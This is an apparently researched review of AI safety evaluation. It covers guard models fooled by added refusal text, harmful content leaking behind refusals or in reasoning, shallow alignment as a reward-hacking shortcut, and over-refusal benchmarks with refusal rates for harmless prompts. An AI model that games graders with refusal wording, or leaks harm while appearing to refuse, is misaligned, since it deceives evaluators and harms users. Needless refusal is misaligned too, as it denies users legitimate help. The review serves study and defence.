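The worst model's rate of 3.05% is about 1,250 prompts, and the best model's 0.02% is about eight. These are shares of all prompts, including many that the models had no reason to refuse, so the rate among refusals alone could be considerably higher. Some answers below the threshold may also not be refusals. For six of the ten models in the table, harmless reasoning followed by an unsafe answer was the more common failure, so checking only the reasoning would also miss harm.

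The importance of a leak in the reasoning depends on who can read it. If the developer hides the reasoning, the user sees only the refusal. If the developer displays it, stores it in logs or passes it to other programs, the harmful detail can reach other people or programs even though the model refused. A grader that reads only the final answer, as OpenAI's GPT-5 graders did, cannot distinguish these responses from refusals with harmless reasoning.

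Guard models are also less accurate at judging reasoning than final answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 of them in August 2026 using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that are flagged). WildGuard scored 69.9% on final answers and 59.6% on reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on both, with a much smaller gap (86.1% and 84.3%).

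Wu and colleagues also asked the guards to quote the passage that justified each verdict. Even the best guard's quotations overlapped little with the reference passages, with a word-level F1 below 15%, so developers cannot yet rely on a guard to locate the dangerous part of a long trace. Across the benchmark, 46% of traces and 45% of answers were unsafe, but these rates do not represent normal behaviour because two of the four models that wrote the responses had been edited to suppress refusals.

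Private information can leak through reasoning too. Across 4,000 test cases in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), four models revealed a sensitive conclusion in both the reasoning and the final answer in 2,855 cases, only in the reasoning in 440 (11.0%), and only in the final answer in 402. These cases tested privacy and involved no refusals, but they give the same reason to grade the reasoning and the final answer separately.

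### How refusal wording misleads guard models

In WildGuardMix, no refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled harmful, so a guard model trained on it can do well on that data by treating any refusal as harmless, whatever else the response contains. In August 2026, Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned this shortcut. They added a short refusal to responses with harmful content, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether the guard changed its verdict to harmless.

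They call their measure the detection failure rate. Let D be the set of all harmful responses in the test. For each response x in D, let F(x) be 1 if the guard correctly labels the original as harmful but labels it harmless after the addition of at least one of three refusals. Otherwise F(x) is 0. Then:

Detection failure rate = Σ F(x) / |D|

A harmful response that the guard missed before any text was added scores 0, so the rate counts only new errors. For comparison, the researchers also added three sentences that were not refusals. The table gives results for text added at the start of the 282 harmful responses in the WildGuard test set.

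| Guard model | Training data | Harmful responses caught originally | Failure rate, refusal added | Failure rate, control text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

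Without the added refusals, WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses. Adding them made it miss a further 37.7% of all harmful responses, which is 56% of those it had caught. One of the three refusals was enough to produce the whole effect.

The two Nemotron guards reacted barely more to refusals than to control text. Their training data included 5,200 extra safe responses, many of which offered other help, explained the harm or redirected the conversation. Training on varied safe responses may make a guard less likely to rely on refusal phrases. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the training data caused the difference. An experiment on WildGuard supports the idea that the meaning of the refusal matters. A fragment that did not express a refusal changed no verdicts, and the failure rate rose as the researchers completed the refusal.

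The team also found this weakness in guards whose developers have not published their training data. In the same test, two sizes each of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard had failure rates between 6.0% and 18.1%. Smaller versions of a guard generally failed more often, by about 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average. Guards also failed when the refusal came at the end of a response. WildGuard's highest failure rate, 59.4%, was on such responses in a second dataset.

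Some guards also report whether a response is a refusal, but rechecking every response labelled both "refusal" and "harmless" would miss many of these errors. When an added refusal changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, its refusal label changed only 62% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%.

These results also bear on published safety figures. *Which Words a Model Fears* uses separate graders for refusal and harm to avoid confusing them, but its harm labels come from GuardReasoner 8B. Separate labels help only if refusal wording doesn't affect the harm labels. If a model in that study refused and then gave harmful content, GuardReasoner could have missed the harm because of the refusal.

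Feng and colleagues then repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They looked for the small components of the network (attention heads and neurons) that contributed most to the shortcut, and switched them off. The search used 300 examples in which a refusal had changed a correct verdict, along with ordinary refusals and compliant responses to protect normal behaviour. They switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

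The repair reduced the mean failure rate for refusals at the start of a response from 16.4% to 3.4% on the first dataset and from 20.4% to 4.1% on the second. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. GuardReasoner 1B improved least, and its failure rate was still 11.7%. The guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before and caught more harmful responses on average, 76.7% compared with 71.6%. The repair also worked for positions and datasets that the search had not used, but the researchers developed and tested it with the same three refusals, so it may work less well on refusals with different wording.

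### General-purpose models as judges

A developer can give a general-purpose model written instructions and ask it to judge, instead of using a guard model. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 such judges, all from generations that newer models have since replaced. In their tie test, the judge compares a response with the same response preceded by an apology and has to say which is safer. The correct answer is a tie. The score is the percentage of wins for the version with the apology minus the percentage for the original, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

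GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o 83, meaning they nearly always called the apologetic version safer. Most of the other models also strongly favoured it, but not all did. Command R Plus scored −2, close to a perfect 0, and the smaller Command R scored −49, meaning it preferred responses without the apology.

The test exaggerates the practical effect, because the judge compares two responses that differ only in the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had the judges compare responses from two different models, and added the apology to all the responses from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by more than two points with nine of the 11 judges. With Mistral Large, which scored 39 in the tie test, the win rate changed by only one point. The order of the responses often had a larger effect than the apology, with a shift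 of up to 29 points.

A shift of 15 points could still reverse a close comparison between two models. The usual check, measuring a judge's agreement with human annotators, would not necessarily reveal this bias, because judges with higher agreement were not consistently less biased. Panels of judges did better than single judges, but added text still affected even the best panel.

Changing a response's style can mislead a grader even when the response contains no refusal. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on responses that a language model had rewritten in other styles while keeping their meaning. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals. With one style, the share of harmful responses that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points, from 12% to 36%. The test included only 50 harmful responses,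 so that increase amounts to 12 more misses.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges in September 2026, and most resisted added refusals. The researchers placed fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the replies. For the replies that a judge had first labelled correctly, they counted how often the added text changed the verdict. They also showed most of the judges the same unmodified reply three times to measure how often a judge's verdicts varied by chance. The table gives the results for a refusal placed before harmful content and omits the eighth judge, a simple phrase matcher.

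| Judge | Correct verdicts changed to "safe" | Disagreement on repeated input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

For Llama Guard 4, the disagreement figure comes from replies with text already added. Only Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o-mini with general instructions made errors clearly beyond chance. Taking the majority of three answers didn't solve the problem, as GPT-4o-mini still changed 18.2% of its correct verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to a different kind of added text, which contained no refusal and changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts.

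The most useful comparison is between the two rows for GPT-4o-mini, which differ only in the instructions. The general instructions already told the judge to ignore tone and to treat a response as unsafe if it refuses and then supplies operational detail. With the shorter content-only rubric, modelled on StrongREJECT, the judge checked only whether the response contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. This cut the error from 19.9% to 1.7%. A developer can make this change without retraining the judge, but the result comes from one small model and needs testing on others.

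The phrase matcher made the opposite error. When the researchers added a sentence that sounded like compliance to the start of genuine refusals, it labelled as unsafe all 287 refusals it had previously labelled safe. Each language-model judge made this error on at most 2.3% of the refusals it had first labelled correctly.

Two people labelled a sample of replies by hand and confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a harmful reply as a refusal. The 19.9% figure is hard to generalise because the added text did more than refuse, so the refusal alone may not explain the effect, and because the general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized models. Zhou and colleagues did not test WildGuard. Their percentage uses only the replies that a judge first got right, so the comparable figure for WildGuard in the August audit is 56%,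 not 37.7%.

GPT-4o-mini's error rate also varied by topic. It was highest for disinformation (46%) and sexual content (44%), while the model made no errors on the 17 replies about malware and hacking. A grader can therefore have a low average error rate and still do poorly on the topic a developer cares about most.

A grader that ignores refusal wording can still be inaccurate. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful responses in the unmodified sample used by Eiras and colleagues, but about a third of those in Feng and colleagues' test set. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, when the requests were disguised, none of the seven automated judges had both the highest detection rate for unsafe responses and the lowest false alarm rate. Before relying on a grader, a developer needs to know how often it misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones, measured on responses like those it will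 score.

### From grader errors to a wrong safety score

In the experiments with added refusals, researchers wrote the refusal and attached it to a finished response. The results show what a grader would reward if a model produced such a response, but only training experiments can show whether training has led any model to do so. Refusals that leak harmful content may also differ when a model writes them itself. For example, the harmful content may be vaguer, and a grader may find these refusals easier or harder to recognise.

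A grader that misses harmful responses worded as refusals can make one model look safer than another that does equal harm. Suppose two models each give 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and the grader misses 38% of the harmful responses worded as refusals but makes no other mistakes. If the first model words 10 of its harmful responses as refusals, the grader misses about four and reports 96. If the second model words 90 of them as refusals, the grader misses about 34 and reports 66.

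| Harmful responses | Worded as refusals | Missed by the grader | Reported as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| 100 | 90 | 34.2 | 65.8 |

More generally, if a share s of H harmful responses is worded as refusals and the grader misses a share m of those, it reports H × (1 − m × s) harmful responses. Reported harm falls by almost a third between the two models, although the actual harm is the same. A real grader with WildGuard's error rates would do worse, because it also misses many harmful responses that contain no refusal.

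Checking the grader's accuracy once would not prevent this mistake. The grader looks reliable on the first model's responses, where it catches 96% of the harm, but it catches only 66% on the second model's. The catch rate could fall in the same way during training if more of a model's harmful responses came to include refusals. The developer would need to measure m on a set of harmful responses worded as refusals, and to estimate s from the responses of each new version of the model.

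Estimating s requires people to read a large sample of the refusals that the grader passed. If 0.58% of refusals leak, the share labelled harmful in GR-Train, a random sample of 100 has about a 56% chance (0.9942¹⁰⁰) of containing no leaks. Reviewers would need to read about 515 refusals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. If they read 515 and find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.58% of refusals leak. A model that refuses a million requests could still produce nearly 6,000 leaks.

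## Testing how far into a response safety training reaches

How easily a model can produce a leaking refusal depends partly on how far into the response its safety training reaches. Researchers call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

### How much an opening can do

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In June 2024 they sent 330 harmful instructions to two since-superseded chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases, and a chat version of Gemma-7B opened 96.7% with a single phrase. Some later models show a similar pattern. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), one or two opening tokens mark the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B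 and Qwen3-8B, and almost none of their compliant answers.

Qi and colleagues then tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had learned only to continue text and had no safety training. They supplied the first words of a refusal, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful responses for two of the five openings they tried.

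| Base model | No opening supplied | Apology only | Apology and start of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

With the longer refusal opening, the base models looked almost as safe as the trained ones. In ordinary text, a speaker who has just declined to help seldom goes on to help, and base models learn this pattern in pretraining. The 1% to 2% of responses that were still harmful began with the refusal and then gave harmful content anyway. Their true share may be higher, because an apology can lead a GPT-4 grader to rate a harmful response as safe.

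Qi and colleagues describe this as a possible shortcut, or reward hacking scheme, for safety training. A grader rewards responses that refuse and stay harmless. The model can earn that reward by becoming more likely to open with a refusal, because the base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun. The safety score then rises almost to its maximum, although the model has learned nothing new about which content is harmful.

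A score that counts harmful answers can improve greatly even if training changes only the first token. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rest, given that token, has a probability of 0.4, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.2. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.0004. The score improves 500-fold, but the model is as likely as before to finish a harmful answer once it has begun one. Safety can therefore fail whenever a response does not open with a refusal.

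The experiment with base models shows only that the shortcut would work. To find out whether models learn it in actual safety training, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and base models at every position in a response.

### Measuring the change token by token

Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a single token. The penalty in the reinforcement-learning reward uses the same quantity for whole responses. Let x be the request and y₁ … yₖ₋₁ the response so far. If P is the trained model's probability for a possible next token v, and Q is the base model's, then the divergence at position k is:

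Dₖ = Σ P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × ln [P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / Q(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

In a simplified case, the model can only refuse at this point or continue with the harmful answer. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate shallow training.

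| Position | Trained model refuses | Base model refuses | Calculation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90) | 2.0 nats |
| Deep inside a harmful answer | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 ln(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.98) | 0.002 nats |

The divergence between the two models is about 900 times as large at the first token as it is deep in the answer. There, safety training makes almost no difference, and both models nearly always continue answering.

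Qi and colleagues measured the divergence by having both models process the same harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions, so that any difference came from the models and not the text. For Llama and Gemma alike, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a gentler decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 nats early in the response to about 0.5 later.

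A late divergence of 0.5 nats does not show that safety training reached that far. The measure counts any change in the probabilities, including a preference for bullet points, and chat models also differ from their base versions because they were trained to converse and follow instructions. A figure near zero is easier to interpret, because it means that no training changed the model's behaviour at that point. The model's developer can reduce the ambiguity by comparing the versions from just before and just after safety training.

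A developer who measures divergence also needs to check the model's behaviour, because the chance that the model refuses deep inside an answer matters more for safety than its distance from the base model. In the simplified case above, the trained model's chance is 3%. The developer can estimate this chance by counting how often the model stops at different depths.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

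Reinforcement learning scores only responses that the model writes itself. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what follows one. If one response in 10,000 has a harmful opening, a training run with 50,000 responses to harmful requests contains about five examples. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example replies do not naturally start to help with something harmful and then refuse.

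Training on the later words of a refusal also changes the model little, because the base model can already predict them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalized this idea as a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training example has probability p, its loss is −ln p. The gradient with respect to that token's logit, which determines how strongly training adjusts the model, has size 1 − p. An opening token with a probability of 0.10 has a gradient of 0.90, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of 0.01, so the opening token gets a correction 90 times as strong.

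The theorem assumes that for any small number ε, there is a position in the training response after which the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The tokens after that position then contribute gradients of at most about √ε, and the probabilities at those positions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

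To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. The researchers call this evidence for a "soft" version of their assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, which can be worded in many ways.

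At that level the theorem proves nothing, because with ε at 0.5 its bound on how sensitive the probabilities are to the logits is looser than a limit that holds for every model. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.5, a little over half that of the opening token in the example, and an average of 0.5 probably mixes nearly certain tokens with ones that are hard to predict. The underlying idea can therefore explain why the opening changes more, but not why the rest would hardly change. The theorem also caps the learning rate so tightly that the model's weights cannot move far in total, which by itself limits how much any late token can change.

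The proof does not cover reinforcement learning, the method that matters most for refusal rewards. The reinforcement learning gradient contains the same factor 1 − p for each token the model writes, multiplied by how much better than expected the response scored. The model should therefore learn little from predictable tokens here too, and the lack of responses that start badly adds to the problem.

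Bach and colleagues instead argue that early tokens get more of the training signal because they influence everything after them, which leaves learning incomplete later in the response. They measure incomplete learning by counting tokens that the base model favours more than the trained model does. But any change to the model must produce some of these tokens, because probabilities add up to one. In harmful contexts, the researchers also found more of them early in the response (45) than late (35), whereas unfinished learning at the end would suggest the opposite. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

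Bach and colleagues' intervention is more convincing than their explanation. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the probability of the tokens that the base model favoured. Among responses that had already started badly, the share that became harmful fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. The method exaggerates any difference between the trained and base models, so its success suggests that training had left some safety-relevant difference later in the response, but one too weak to change the output by itself.

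### Training on recovery from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tried to fill the gap in the training data. They built 256 examples in which a response begins with part of a harmful answer, then switches to a refusal. In half of the training steps, the harmful part was between 1 and 100 tokens long, and in the other half the refusal came immediately. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's original answers, so that it would keep its normal behaviour.

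The training made Llama-2-7B-Chat much better at stopping partway through a harmful answer. After five tokens of such an answer, the original model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. After 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. Divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions, as expected if the training reached further into the response. The model lost little usefulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% before retraining.

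These tests stayed within the 100 tokens that the training examples covered. Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of recovery training protects less well when the model begins to refuse and only later produces harmful content, as in a leaking refusal. A model that recovers well from a harmful opening may therefore still recover poorly from a leak.

If a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its response, limiting changes to those tokens during later training should help preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, a harmless task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to the rest, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). Gemma's rate hardly changed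 under either method, so not every model loses its safety training this easily.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, describe a remedy that does not change the model's weights. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of their turn, and refusals usually come right after those tokens. The method inserts the tokens again at regular intervals while the model is writing. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens of a fresh reply, and the system stops the original response if the fresh one is a refusal. In the other, a linear probe (a very simple classifier) is applied to the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens, and the system stops the response if the probe detects signs of harm.

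The table compares these methods for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The middle column gives the range across four sets of harmful requests. The last column gives results on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Version | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
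| Any-Depth, fresh reply | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth, probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

Recovery training still helps at 500 tokens, but it misses about half of the harmful answers. The last column makes the two Any-Depth methods look better than they are, because their figures count only the alarms raised by the periodic checks and leave out the 14% of these requests that the underlying model still refuses. The middle column also mixes measures. For the first two rows, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, which would miss a model that turned away from the harmful answer without explicitly refusing.

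Any-Depth Alignment also withstood further fine-tuning better. After 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate 100 tokens into a harmful answer fell from 90% to 10%. Any-Depth Alignment's probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. However, some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops it, and only a developer with access to the model's internal activity can use the probe. The method also adds a monitor instead of changing what the model would write. *Any-Depth Alignment* appeared in October 2025, and in June 2026 *Beyond Safe Data* still called deep alignment an open challenge.

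### Where reasoning models decide

Models that reason in writing before they answer could decide whether to refuse at any point in that reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the reasoning affects that decision. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of reasoning per request and five answers per chain, and StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

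Fixing the chain of reasoning substantially reduced the variation in scores in all four models, so the reasoning affects the outcome. If it had no influence, the scores would vary as much within a chain as over all the answers. For example, if one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a chain averaged only 0.003.

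Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at 32 requests per model for which the choice of chain decided the outcome. They kept the beginning of a chain, had the model rewrite the rest ten times, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and slightly different first sentences with similar meanings led to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Training may account for the difference, but two models are too few to be sure. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's output and has no documented safety training of its own, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies.

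Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found even earlier signs of the decision. They trained a probe on the internal activity of four open reasoning models at the first token of the reasoning. Given a request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the probe picked out the one it would refuse 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The word at that position predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal activity, not the text.

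They also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model answer eight times from each point. If q is the share of refusals among these answers, 4q(1 − q) measures how open the outcome still is. It equals 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a 19-to-1 split gives 0.19. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. For 71% to 92% of these switches, the researchers detected no effect on the final answer.

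The findings of Yamaguchi and Ri are compatible, though they seem to conflict. The first 20% of the reasoning includes the opening sentences, which Yamaguchi and colleagues found so influential in the DeepSeek model. Ri and colleagues' probe makes its prediction before the model writes those sentences, and it is wrong for a sizeable minority of requests. Some of these are probably requests where the reasoning could go either way. The decision comes early for most requests, but for a minority it depends on the first part of the reasoning.

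A model's early decision about a request can still change before it answers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds showed internal activity associated with refusal while processing a harmful request. This activity stayed strong in the chat models when they began to write, but dropped sharply at the first token in the reasoning models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a later drop. Some models kept a strong refusal signal throughout their reasoning and lost it in the last few tokens before the answer, while better-aligned models showed little or no drop. A developer who measures the signal at only one position could miss a drop at another.

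Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the drop at the start by adding one trained token just before the reasoning. The table shows results on StrongREJECT's harmful requests and on XSTest, with and without this token.

| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3% → 2.2% | 5.2% → 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2% → 4.8% | 13.2% → 37.2% |
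| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 11.2% |

Over-refusal rose in all three models. Ri and colleagues found that many of the remedies they tested also increased it. One training method, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with a difficult set of harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. A remedy that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike looks like deeper safety when tested only on harmful ones.

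Recovery training can avoid this if it covers both unsafe and overly cautious reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models flawed reasoning to continue and used reinforcement learning to reward a good final answer. The reasoning began unsafely for harmful requests and too cautiously for harmless ones. Training updated each model only on the tokens it wrote, so it learned to correct the flawed beginning rather than imitate it. Supplying the flawed beginnings also solves the problem that a model rarely produces them on its own.

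Peng and colleagues report average safety gains of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. Helpfulness on tests of over-refusal rose by 7.8%. Both models in the experiment were distilled and started with weak safety training, so they had plenty of room to improve.

Written reasoning can also make a refusal harder to overturn. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) interfered with the internal refusal signal in a distilled 8B model. This reversed 39% of refusals when they left the reasoning in place and 70% when they removed it.

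### Early decisions and sound decisions

The depth of safety training describes where in the response the training had its effect, not how well the model judges harm. A model processes the whole request before it writes the first token, so an early decision can still be a good one. Ri and colleagues say that deciding early is not a failure in itself, since some requests are clear enough to settle at once.

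*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety method in which the model decides how to respond before it replies. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if the label matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. On five tests with harmful multi-turn conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B.

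The training changed the model most in the assessment and around the label, and its effect faded during the reply. By the measure of Qi and colleagues, the effect is still concentrated near the start, but it covers text in which the model considers the request. When Ma and colleagues replaced the label with the opposite one, the safety of the reply changed to match, so the written decision guided the reply. Training without the label was the most damaging change they tried. Training without the assessment reduced safety less but increased over-refusal, which suggests that the assessment made the decision more accurate.

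This reward does not depend on the reply, so a model could earn it by writing "refuse" and then giving the harmful content, which would be a leaking refusal in a new format. Ma and colleagues argue that this did not happen, because a separate grader judged the replies alone and found them safe. The method also increased refusals of harmless requests, a familiar side effect. On XSTest, these rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

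A model's internal activity may also contain information about harm that does not affect its later output. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the original Gemma model almost never stopped 500 tokens into a harmful answer, yet a probe on its internal activity identified nearly all of these answers as harmful. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a similar gap in a small medical test. Signs of a safety concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of 14 requests it later refused and none of 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for six harmful requests it later answered. Signs of the refusal itself mostly appeared only after the model began to write.

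These results are evidence against the idea that shallow training leaves a model unable to tell harmful content from harmless. They are weaker evidence that the model judges harm in any fuller sense, because a probe trained on labelled examples may detect a text's topic or tone instead of its danger. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* was not simply reacting to vocabulary, since it produced very few false positives on XSTest, where harmless requests contain alarming words.

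A depth test can therefore show whether a model is likely to stop once a response has gone wrong, but it gives little evidence about whether the model refuses the right requests. Which requests a model refuses also depends on the wording of its training examples. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models that learned from reasons for declining, without a refusal statement, rejected fewer harmless requests. Inconsistent decisions, like o3's on the two fireworks requests, are stronger evidence of poor judgment. A developer can look for them by changing how a request sounds, while keeping the information it asks for the same, and checking whether the decision changes.

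## Measuring refusals of harmless requests

An over-refusal test uses harmless requests that share alarming wording with harmful ones. For example, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" both contain the word "shoot", and a model that refuses both is probably reacting to that word. The test also needs to include the harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

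### What the standard tests cover

XSTest, from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts, written by hand and checked by experts, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories that models commonly refuse. It also has a harder subset that still gives strong models trouble, and a set of toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything. The 80,000 prompts were generated automatically, so it is hard to be sure that all of them are harmless.

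A model can refuse far more often on one of the two tests than on the other. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but only 1.6% of XSTest's. Teuken, a European model, refused 4.6% on OR-Bench and 11.1% on XSTest. XSTest mainly tests whether single words mislead a model, while OR-Bench has more requests whose purpose is ambiguous.

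The audit's XSTest refusal rates are probably too low. Each is a multiple of 1/450, and XSTest has 450 prompts, so the researchers seem to have divided the number of harmless prompts refused by the total number of prompts. Dividing by the 250 harmless prompts instead would raise Teuken's rate to 20% and Airavata's to 2.8%.

Both tests are in English and use single questions, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in long conversations or when using tools. XSTest has also been public long enough for researchers to train on it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts for training and then included XSTest among its tests of over-refusal. A model that scores well after such training may still refuse new harmless prompts.

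Partial refusals should be counted separately from full answers and full refusals. The old reply to the Linux question, for example, declined and later listed the kill command. A keyword search would count it as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* counts partial refusals and overly cautious replies as failures to answer, and Anthropic counts the harmless prompts that a model declined to engage with. A developer who records all three kinds of reply separately can compare results with any of these measures.

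### Current rates of both errors

The audit also measured how often each model responded to toxic prompts with unsafe content. The table shows some of the audit's OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
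| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation with how often it helped with harmful ones (−0.03). But the models differ in training data, size and general competence, so this doesn't show that a developer can reduce one error in a given model without affecting the other.

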